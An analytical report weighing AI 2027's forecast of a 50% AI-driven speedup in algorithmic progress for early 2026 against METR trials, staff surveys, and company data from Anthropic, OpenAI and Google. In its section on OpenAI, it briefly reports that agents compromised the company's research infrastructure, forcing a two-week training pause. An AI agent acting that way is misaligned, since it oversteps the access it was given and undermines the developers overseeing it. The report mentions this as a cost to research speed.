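# AI 2027's forecast that AI would speed up algorithmic progress by 50% in early 2026

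## What did AI 2027 predict, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

AI 2027 is a mostly month-by-month scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop from mid-2025 to the end of the decade. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, published it in April 2025. According to its *About Us* page, four people wrote the content. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland tops the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen came from AI safety research and advocacy, and Romeo Dean specialises in forecasting chip production and use. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it more engaging. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional leading AI company that trains AI systems to do AI research and uses each one to help build the next. By December 2027 OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning an AI much better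 than the best human at every cognitive task.

AI 2027 makes this forecast in a chapter headed "Early 2026: Coding Automation". By then OpenBrain has trained Agent-1, a model that is "great at helping with AI research", and keeps deploying improved versions of it inside the company. With its help, OpenBrain's staff are "making algorithmic progress 50% faster than they would without AI assistants". Algorithmic progress here means improving the methods that turn computing power into AI capability, rather than using more computing power.

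In the same sentence, AI 2027 says that OpenBrain is going "faster than their competitors", and calls this more important. It puts the other companies three to nine months behind. By early 2026 in the scenario, several rivals have public models that match Agent-0, OpenBrain's previous release, while OpenBrain's own researchers already work with something better. AI 2027 ties the speed-up to having the model, saying that China's research could also speed up by nearly 50% if it stole Agent-1. So the forecast needs one company to be getting clearly more out of AI than its rivals. If every company sped up equally, the forecast could be right about the 50% but wrong about the competitors. The passage gives no figure for the rivals' speed-up.

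AI 2027 calls its forecast through 2026 "substantially more grounded" than what follows, because it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. The more extreme events of 2027 depend on AI greatly accelerating AI research, and in the scenario that acceleration first becomes large enough to matter in early 2026.

### What "50% faster" means

AI 2027 defines the speedup using an "AI R&D progress multiplier", or progress multiplier for short. This is the number of weeks a company would need without AI help to make the algorithmic progress it makes in one week with it. "50% faster" means a multiplier of 1.5, so a company that held that speed for a year would make as much algorithmic progress as it would in eighteen months without AI.

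The 1.5 multiplier covers the whole research process, including the days that researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish, so reaching it requires much more than writing code 50% faster. A tool that helps a programmer finish a script in half the time doesn't shorten the training run that the script launches.

The 50% speedup doesn't include growth in computing power. AI 2027 estimates that better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and more computing power accounts for the rest. If algorithmic progress runs at 1.5 times its normal speed and computing power grows at its usual rate, AI progress as a whole speeds up by about 25%. AI 2027 makes the same adjustment later in the story, where a multiplier of 10 on algorithmic progress makes total progress only about five times faster.

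The multiplier is also a relative speed. It compares AI-assisted research with unassisted research on the same remaining problems, so a multiplier of 100 doesn't guarantee 100 times the progress of an earlier year. In AI 2027's example, the cost of training a model like GPT-4 halves every year with ordinary human research. If AI then raised the multiplier to 100, the cost would start to halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times in total before the easy discoveries ran out.

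A chart of algorithmic efficiency therefore can't show on its own whether the forecast was right. It tracks how fast methods improved, while the multiplier compares that speed with how fast the same company would have improved them in the same month without its AI assistants. The trend could be flat even with a multiplier of 1.5 if good ideas were getting harder to find, or steep with no speedup from AI (a multiplier of 1) if the company had hired heavily.

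In an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland explained that AI 2027's original timelines model had wrongly treated a doubling of research speed as a doubling of progress over time, because each further improvement takes more research effort than the last. The mistake made the model's later milestones arrive too early, but it doesn't change what the figure of 1.5 for early 2026 means.

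### Without which AI?

The baseline for the 50% speedup is ambiguous. The scenario's wording implies a company with no AI assistants at all, and Lifland restated the claim to AXRP in that form, as 1.5 times the speed "if it were just humans". But in *Takeoff Forecast*, a technical supplement to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) ask how many weeks with "no post-2024 AIs" would match one week with them. That comparison company keeps its 2024 chatbots and coding assistants, so the multiplier is slightly lower for the same actual rate of progress. The supplement's summary table has a column headed "AI vs. humans-only", which suggests that Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't intend a distinction between the two baselines.

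The discrepancy is probably small. The forecasters put the multiplier from AI's entire contribution in April 2025 at between 1.03 and 1.3, according to figures the blogger Steve Newman collected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. The multiplier at the end of 2024 can hardly have been larger. Still, if an observer thinks the true multiplier is now close to 1.5, a few percent could decide whether they judge the forecast correct.

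A second complication, which may matter more, is that Kokotajlo and Lifland let AI systems play a "static role" even in the imagined company without AI help. The AI systems may generate synthetic training data, serve as the teacher in distillation (training one model to imitate another) and be the subjects of experiments. They may not write the experiment code, propose ideas or improve the training process. Training a company's next model on text written by its current one therefore doesn't count towards the speedup, however much the new model improves. In a reply to Newman, Lifland said he was unsure that this was the right choice for synthetic data and was open to changing it.

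The imagined company also keeps hiring staff and adding chips at historical rates. AI 2027 assumes this so that a real company couldn't raise its multiplier just by laying off the people whom AI had replaced. No company runs a copy of itself under these conditions, so every figure for the multiplier, including AI 2027's own, is an estimate from indirect evidence.

### Where 1.5 sits on the scenario's path

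The figure for early 2026 is the first rung of a ladder that gets steep quickly.

| Time in the scenario | What OpenBrain has | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| End of 2026 | Later versions of Agent-1 | about 1.9 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 or 5 |
| June 2027 | Many more copies of Agent-3 | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | about 50 |

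The 1.9 comes from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and fits the story's remark that the latest Agent-1 could double the pace of algorithmic progress. March 2027 has two values because the superhuman coder speeds up progress fourfold in the story and fivefold in the supplement. *AI 2027* defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply.

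In the March 2027 entry, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder makes the coding part of research about a hundred times faster, but they still expect a progress multiplier of only 5. Their model therefore already assumes that progress speeds up much less than coding does. The early 2026 forecast depends on how large that gap is when the AI is an assistant that AI 2027 likens to a "scatterbrained employee".

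### How much faster would people have to work?

AI 2027 doesn't derive its 1.5 multiplier from a stated coding speed, so the two conversions below are this report's own calculations. They use different simplifications and disagree in places.

The first uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one part of a process gets faster and the rest doesn't, the saving can never exceed the time which that part took to begin with. Let coding take a share s of the research cycle, and let AI make it k times faster. Then:

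progress multiplier = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If coding fills half of a research cycle and AI doubles coding speed, coding shrinks to a quarter of the original cycle time while the other work still takes half. The cycle then takes three quarters as long, which is a multiplier of 1.33. To reach 1.5, coding would have to fill two thirds of the original cycle if AI doubled its speed, or 44% if AI made it four times faster. Even if AI made coding instant, coding would have to fill at least one third of the original cycle.

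It is unclear whether coding fills a third of the research cycle. In one example, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time. Kwa, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, also uses half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable (Kwa 2026). But these are shares of working hours, and the research cycle also includes waiting for results, so coding may fill a smaller share of it. To make the whole cycle 1.5 times as fast, coding would have to become three times as fast if it fills half of the cycle, or six times as fast if it fills 40%.

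The second conversion starts from experiment compute, the computing power that a company spends on testing research ideas. Imagine that everybody on the staff works twice as fast, at everything, while the company has the same chips. For each hour of thought they now have half the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that researchers with a tenth of their usual compute would progress at 40% of their usual speed. They extend the guess to other cuts by assuming that every tenfold cut has the same proportional effect, which makes half the compute worth about 76% of the usual speed. Staff who work twice as fast therefore progress 2 × 0.76, or about 1.5 times as fast. In general:

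progress multiplier = (labour uplift)^0.6

Labour uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up all the human work in AI research: coding, choosing experiments and interpreting results. Under this rule, the forecast 50% speedup in algorithmic progress requires a labour uplift of about 2. The forecast progress multiplier of 1.9 for the end of 2026 requires an uplift of nearly 3, and the multiplier of 3 for January 2027 requires more than 6.

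The evidence for that exponent is very thin. AI 2027 relies on a Slack survey that asked six AI safety researchers how fast they would go with a tenth of their compute. The median answer was 60% of their current speed, with a range from 20% to no slowdown. A Twitter poll with 185 responses covered only the opposite case, ten times more compute. AI 2027 lowered the 60% to 40% on the reasoning that people at frontier companies depend on compute more than the respondents did. It describes the surveys as informal and "better than nothing", which seems fair. With the original 60%, a multiplier of 1.5 would need a labour uplift of only 1.7, while the lowest answer, 20%, would raise that to 3.8.

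A single exponent doesn't fit the polls well either. If research with a tenth of the compute would run at 40% of its current speed, a single exponent implies that ten times the compute would make it 2.5 times faster. The median answer was 1.18 times in the Slack group and between 1.2 and 2 times on Twitter. Taken at face value, these answers imply that compute limits research speed a lot when it's very scarce and less around present levels. The modest speed-up forecast for early 2026 might then require less labour uplift than the formula implies.

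Kwa uses a rule from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, who suggests that the rate of progress is roughly proportional to labour speed to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. With compute held fixed, Kwa calculates that doubling the rate of progress would require labour to be about 3.5 times as fast. The forecast's 50% speedup would require labour to be about 2.1 times as fast. This gives some support to "staff must work about twice as fast" as a reasonable central reading of the forecast, with wide error bars.

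Doubling researchers' speed at everything takes much more than doubling their coding speed, though. In the simplest of Kwa's models, labour uplift equals the coding uplift (the speed-up in programming alone) raised to the power of coding's share of working time. If that share is half and AI helps with nothing else, coding has to go four times faster to give a labour uplift of 2. This assumes that researchers can partly make up for limited thinking time by writing more code, for instance by testing more variants of an idea when they can't tell which is best. If they can't do that at all, Kwa's more general formula reduces to Amdahl's law, and with coding at half of working time, even instant coding would only double their output.

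On either assumption, a coding uplift of 2 falls well short of the 1.5 progress multiplier that AI 2027 predicted. It gives a labour uplift of 1.3 to 1.4 and a progress multiplier of about 1.2. The AI Futures Project also warned in its grading that doubling coding speed would much less than double the speed of research and development as a whole, because of compute bottlenecks.

### The dispute over Amdahl's law

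Both formulas treat research as a fixed routine in which some steps get faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this misses how a company would reorganise once coding became much faster. Their estimate for the superhuman coder assumes that coding takes almost no time, so the team on the most urgent project is ready with its next experiment as soon as the last one ends, and the company can give that team all its chips. They guess that this would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Researchers could also design smaller experiments, catch bugs before a run starts and stop failing runs early. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied their guesses for these gains, made a deduction because identical AI copies share blind spots, and got 5.8, then settled on 5. Amdahl's law, applied strictly, would allow a multiplier of 5 only if coding took up at least 80% of the research cycle.

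Newman, who had reviewed a draft of the scenario, made the best-known case against this in April 2025. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, he argued that AI research involves far more than designing, running and analysing experiments. People also clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety. He expected AI to be slow to help with some of these jobs, which would then limit how much the whole process could speed up. His main target was the enormous multipliers late in the scenario, but he added that in practice Amdahl's law often starts to limit progress at speed-ups as small as two times. His later essay in Second Thoughts, *When Decades Become Days*, similarly argues that progress depends on talent, compute and data, so making the talent five times more productive gives much less than five times the progress.

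The supplement already contained a reply to this kind of argument. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine an AI that is no help in implementing experiments but superb at choosing them. If implementation takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law would seem to cap the speed-up at two. But if the AI picks experiments that are each three times as valuable, progress triples. Lifland made the same point about compute on the AXRP podcast, saying that research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, multiplies the value of whatever experiment compute a company has, whereas that compute limits how much extra coding labour can help.

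Newman didn't accept that progress is a simple product of the two factors. He also expected AI to become good at implementing experiments well before it became good at choosing them. In the comments under his post, Greenblatt objected that the scenario's later milestones describe AI that beats the best human researchers at the whole job, so no slow human steps would remain. Any argument for a limit would then have to rest on compute. Newman agreed that he had misread the milestones and that his case had mostly depended on the misreading. Kokotajlo thought the analysis had accounted for the bottlenecks, but added that he and his colleagues were "very uncertain".

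That concession does little to support the forecast for early 2026. Agent-1 isn't superhuman at research, and people still do whatever it can't, so the slow human steps remain. Better-chosen experiments can't add much either. AI 2027 gives Agent-2, a year later, the research taste of only a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist, and Agent-1's is presumably worse. The 1.5x speedup therefore has to come largely from faster coding and the more efficient use of compute that it allows. Newman's objection is strongest for this early period, although he made it about the late part of the scenario.

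The authors have since moved somewhat closer to his view. Their December 2025 revision, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), predicted that coding would be fully automated about three to five years later than their earlier model had. They attributed a significant part of the change to expecting AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

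## What have METR's studies found about how much AI speeds up work?

For the forecast to be right, a leading company's staff would have to work about twice as fast as they would without AI. METR has tried several times since early 2025 to measure how much AI speeds up people's work. In its first trial, people worked more slowly with AI than without it.

### The early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) found that developers in METR's study took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects, which they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. On those tasks, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI,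 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

The developers, however, thought AI sped them up. They predicted beforehand that it would cut their task times by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut them by 20%.

A change in task time converts into a speed like this:

speed factor = 1 / (1 + change in task time)

The developers took 19% longer on tasks with AI, so they worked at 84% of their normal speed (1 / 1.19). They believed AI had cut their time by 20%, which would mean they worked at 125% of their normal speed (1 / 0.80). They therefore overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

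This trial is poor evidence about early 2026 because the tools have improved so much since. The setting may also have been unfavourable to AI. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting that might help explain the slowdown, including the projects' size and quality standards. An AI researcher who writes a throwaway script to test an idea faces fewer such demands and might gain more. The gap between perceived and measured speed still matters because many later figures come from asking people how much AI helps them.

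### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and warned that the data were unreliable. The table converts the changes in task time and their confidence intervals into speed factors.

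| Developers | Change in task time | Conversion | Speed factor | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16, early 2025 | +19% | 1 / 1.19 | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| 10 returning, late 2025 | −18% | 1 / 0.82 | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| 47 new, late 2025 | −4% | 1 / 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

Both of the late-2025 intervals include 1, so the data are compatible with no speed-up at all. Neither comes close to 2.

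The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would take it away for half of their tasks, and they were probably the ones who expected AI to help them most. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Both kinds of selection make the measured speed-up too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the selection worse.

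Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the tasks that were slowest without AI, this too would make AI look less useful than it was. Other errors could bias the results in either direction. Developers who ran AI agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to report how long a task had taken. Some also said that the quality of their work, or how much documentation and testing they added, depended on whether they could use AI.

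METR concluded that the estimates were likely a lower bound on the true speed-up for these developers. It thought AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. If AI sped up every missing task by that factor of 10, the missing tasks would have to make up roughly 44% of the returning developers' work, counted in hours without AI, for their overall speedup to reach a factor of 2 (0.56 × 0.82 + 0.44 × 0.10 ≈ 0.50). For the new developers, the share would be about 53%. METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of tasks and developers, so it probably explains only part of the gap between the measured speedups and 2. The developers who refused to take part might have gained much more,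 but the trial has no data on them.

The tasks that developers did submit don't point to large hidden gains either. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample. The estimate was 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. Even if 25% means a reduction in time, that developer worked only 1.33 times as fast with AI.

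### What technical workers report

METR's next study was a survey, so it didn't require anyone to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics, PhD students and founders. It published the results in May in *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*.

The survey asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent said AI made them 3 times as fast, but the median increase in the value of respondents' work was 1.4 to 2 times. That range comes from three differently worded questions. One asked how long the respondent would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. METR had expected some of the wordings to give roughly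 matching answers and was surprised when they didn't, which suggests that people find these questions hard.

Speed can rise more than value because people change what they work on. METR gives the example of an academic who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week making a small website with AI, when building it by hand would have taken 30 times as long. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 156 hours (36 for the other work and 120 for the website), so the speed-up is 3.9 times. But the academic would never have built the website without AI, and it adds little to their research. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), METR therefore separates the speed-up on tasks that people would have done anyway, the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the change in value. Epoch AI, a research group, similarly warns about its own estimates of how long engineers' code would have taken without AI. Engineers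 without AI would build less or build differently, so the time apparently saved overstates the productivity gain.

Labour uplift is much closer to the value of researchers' work than to its speed. Researchers who use AI to make dashboards that nobody needs can accurately report being three times as fast while algorithmic progress barely changes. The survey's value figure, 1.4 to 2, is therefore the one to compare with the forecast.

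Respondents may have overestimated their uplift. On one of the value questions, they put it at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. But March 2025 was in the middle of the period when the first trial measured a slowdown. The people and tasks were different, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. If respondents' 2026 estimates were too high by a factor of 1.5, as the trial developers' estimates were, the range of 1.4 to 2 would fall to about 0.9 to 1.3. That correction is probably too large, since people have had another year to learn what the tools are good for.

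METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff know about the perception gap and correct for it, which would make their answers more accurate. They might also be overcorrecting, or doing work that AI helps with less.

The sample may also have pushed the answers up. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to finish a long survey. METR also looked closely at seven people who had given at least two answers of 10 times or more. It found public work by only two of them, and was confident that both were overstating the gain. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report because of the survey's small sample and framing.

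### Later results

In February, METR had listed fixed-task experiments, in which everybody does the same job, among its possible replacements for the trial. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot of this kind from late November. Participants had eight working hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, which gives an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast.

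This design prevents participants from withholding tasks, and the task is closer to AI research than most open-source work is. But nobody worked without AI, and Opus 4.6 was already in use in February 2026, so the pilot measures how much AI assistance improved after the date of the forecast and can't show the size of the uplift at that date.

METR also studied Anthropic from the inside from August to October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. These estimates concern AI progress rather than how fast people work, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from them to estimate labour uplift. Cotra works at METR but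 had no part in the assessment.

Cotra reasons that if AI makes overall progress about twice as fast, algorithmic progress must have sped up perhaps 2 to 3 times. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally, that requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9, the square of the speed-up. The uplift also has to keep growing to maintain the new pace, because the easy ideas run out. Cotra estimates an uplift of about 10 but stresses that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

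An uplift of 10 doesn't fit well with the November pilot. If Fable 5 makes people 1.8 times as fast as Opus 4.6 does, an uplift of 10 from Fable 5 would mean that Opus 4.6 already gave an uplift of more than 5, far above the typical answer in METR's survey. Both figures could be right, because Anthropic's staff may have had much better models than Fable 5 by October and one short task can't represent all of research, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely heavily on the 10. The 10 also describes October 2026, while the forecast is for early 2026. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. Cotra's square rule agrees fairly well with the requirement for early 2026, since a multiplier of 1.5 would need a labour uplift of 2.25.

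### Did anyone have a labour uplift of 2 in early 2026?

At face value, the survey's 1.4 to 2 would give a progress multiplier of about 1.2 to 1.5 under Kokotajlo and Lifland's rule. The forecast of 1.5 is at the top of that range, and the range would be lower if people overestimate their own gains. The trials suggest smaller gains, but they cover only programming, and their data come from before or very close to the forecast's date.

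A more serious problem for judging this forecast is that the developers and survey respondents METR studied mostly worked outside frontier companies and used public tools. Staff at a frontier company probably gain more from AI, because they get better models earlier and can use far more computing power to run them.

There is some evidence for this from Anthropic. The company reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, from which Kwa estimated a labour uplift of about 2.5. The first quarter matters more here because the forecast was for early 2026. In that quarter, code output per person was 5.8 times the 2021–2024 level, up from 2.5 times the quarter before. Kwa links the jump to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic didn't announce until April. OpenBrain is in a similar position with Agent-1 in AI 2027. Kwa's simplest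 model takes the square root of the 5.8 figure, which gives a first-quarter labour uplift of 2.4.

But AI tends to write longer code for the same job. In METR's first trial, developers added about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although that estimate is very uncertain. Correcting for the extra length lowers the first-quarter figure from 2.4 to 1.8. Accounting for code that people would not have written by hand would lower it further, while including any help with work other than coding would raise it.

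*My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from shortly before the Mythos announcement, gives lower estimates. It puts the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026, rising to about 1.6 at OpenAI and Anthropic.

A labour uplift of 2 at the leading company in early 2026 is therefore plausible, but somewhat above what most of this evidence supports. A better survey of staff wouldn't settle the forecast either. METR says it doesn't know how to turn people's answers about their own work into an estimate of how much faster AI is improving.

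## What do the AI companies report, and has algorithmic progress sped up?

METR mostly studied people outside the frontier companies. Those companies have since published a lot about their own researchers, but almost none of it measures the progress multiplier.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its staff how much its models help them. It reports the answers in system cards, the documents it releases with new models to describe their abilities and safety tests.

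| Model | Date | Who answered | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Staff picked from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | Median 1.25 |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Heavy users | Median 2, mean above 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 staff | Mean 2.5, range 1.3 to 8 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Staff | Geometric mean 4 |

The AI Futures Project argues from the first and last rows that uplift is growing fast. The reported gain over working without AI rose from 25% to 300% in seven months, doubling more than three times. The group says that even if staff exaggerate, the growth is real unless they now exaggerate much more than they used to.

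But the rows aren't directly comparable. The Sonnet 4.5 figure is a median among very heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while the Mythos figure is a geometric mean, which a few very high answers can pull up. The choice of average matters a lot, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) gives a median of 2 for Opus 4.5 but a mean above 3. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a mean of 2.5 for Opus 4.6, so comparing means would implausibly suggest that the newer model helped less. The Opus 4.6 mean comes from only 16 respondents, and leaving out a single answer of 8 would lower it to about 2.2.

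It's also unclear what the staff were estimating. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt asked what Anthropic meant by "productivity uplift". On one straightforward reading, a fourfold uplift means Anthropic would be as happy with no AI and technical employees who could each do four hours of work in every hour. That labour uplift of 4 would give a progress multiplier of about 2.3. Greenblatt doubted the figure meant this and wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if it did.

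Anthropic said that it took the figure of 4 seriously and that the figure matched its own experience of the model. But when Anthropic asked 18 staff about Mythos Preview's strengths and limitations, only one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. METR, reviewing the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, also objected to how granular the questions were.

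### From a coding uplift of 4 to a progress multiplier

If the 4 is a coding uplift, coding takes half of researchers' working time, and AI helps with nothing else, then Kwa's simplest model gives a labour uplift of √4 = 2. Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's rule, this becomes a progress multiplier of 2^0.6, or about 1.5, which matches the 50% speedup that AI 2027 forecast.

The example uses favourable assumptions, though. If writing more code can't make up for limited thinking time, the labour uplift is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6 and the multiplier is 1.3. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in METR's first trial did, the true coding uplift was 2.7, and the multiplier is about 1.3 even under Kwa's more favourable model.

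Kokotajlo discounts the 4 more heavily, putting coding uplift at 2 in the AI Futures Project's update for the second quarter of 2026. One of his reasons was a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI was speeding up research labour as a whole by a factor of 1.7, which would give a multiplier of about 1.4.

Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, so the figure of 4 can only apply to the later part of "early 2026". Before that, its staff had Opus 4.5 and then Opus 4.6. A coding uplift of 2 to 2.5 gives a multiplier of 1.2 to 1.3 under the same assumptions.

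Anthropic's estimates of how much AI progress has sped up are far lower than its staff's estimates of their own productivity gains. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the system card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12 by November. If 12 is a labour uplift, Kokotajlo and Lifland's rule implies that algorithmic progress was 4.4 times as fast and overall AI progress 2.7 times as fast, well above METR's central estimate of about 2. Either the staff overestimate, or much of the extra labour goes into problems that have become harder, as Cotra argues.

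Anthropic also has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". It would meet this if AI were plausibly making capabilities advance twice as fast as in any sustained period before AI contributed much to research. Cotra reports that Anthropic said in its S-1, a filing US companies make before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. If algorithms account for half of AI progress, the forecast's 50% speedup in algorithmic progress would raise the overall pace by only 25%. Algorithmic progress would have to triple in speed to double the overall pace. Anthropic could therefore have matched the forecast in early 2026 without coming near its own threshold.

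### OpenAI's completion rates

OpenAI has mostly published figures on how its researchers use agents. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests that the company had not reorganised its research around them in early 2026. At the start of the year, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. The agents' total running time stayed below the staff's total working time until June, then rose to about three times as much by mid-August.

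OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long they would take a person. Between January and July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty, but agents still needed a lot of human steering, especially on complex tasks.

A completion rate can't be read directly as a progress multiplier, because it leaves out how much each task mattered, how long people spent checking the result and how much of their work they couldn't delegate. As a rough illustration, suppose agents could complete a quarter of all research work unaided, and that completed tasks took none of the researchers' time and failed ones saved none. Researchers would then do the other 75% themselves, which gives a labour uplift of 1 / 0.75 = 1.33 and a progress multiplier of about 1.2. If agents could complete half of the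 work, the labour uplift would be 2 and the multiplier about 1.5.

The gain at a given success rate could be higher than this, because agents can run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. An agent can also save a lot of time on a task that doesn't count as unaided because someone had to correct it once. OpenAI found that people had intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. But the gain could easily be lower, since people choose which tasks to hand over and probably keep the ones they expect agents to fail.

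OpenAI also expects bottlenecks to make overall progress lag behind its usage figures, because as agents take over more work, the tasks they are worst at will fill more of researchers' time. Among researchers who ran experiments, the number per person reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly since 2025.

Agents also cause delays. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. A fair estimate of the multiplier would subtract such delays, because a company without agents wouldn't have had them.

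### Engineers' output at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI develops its coding agent, Codex, in a public repository, so outsiders can examine its engineers' output. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long each accepted code change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. It then added up the estimated hours for each day's work by 41 core contributors.

| Quarter | Days with 12 or more hours of unassisted work | Days with 24 or more hours |
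|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q4 2025 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Output rose sharply in the first quarter of 2026, the period the forecast covered. The early figures are uncertain, since the 2.0% for spring 2025 represents about two days out of 101. The three AI judges also disagreed about how big the changes were. For the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. They agreed much more about which changes were bigger, so the trend is more reliable than the estimated hours.

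Even so, on 82% of the days in that first quarter, the accepted code would have taken less than 12 hours to write by hand. The contributors may have done other work on those days. But they were building a software product, and AI probably helps more with that than with deciding how to train a better model. Epoch AI also treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave a cruder figure in 2026, reporting that AI generates half of Google's new code. That figure covers all of Google, not just the researchers at Google DeepMind, and it doesn't measure how much sooner projects finish. Without comparable figures from the leading companies, outsiders can't tell whether one of them was speeding up more than its rivals, which AI 2027 called the more important part of its forecast.

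### What OpenAI's loss record shows

Instead of asking how fast people work, we can look at how fast the models improve. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), while recent models have gone below 0.8.

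In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

This doesn't mean a progress multiplier of 7, partly because the comparison is with an unusually slow period. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when most of its progress came from later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen code is small.

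Another plausible explanation involves little help from AI. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, the fix let OpenAI apply a backlog of ordinary human research and use computing power it had been unable to exploit. gw doesn't claim this is definitely true, only that other explanations have to be more convincing.

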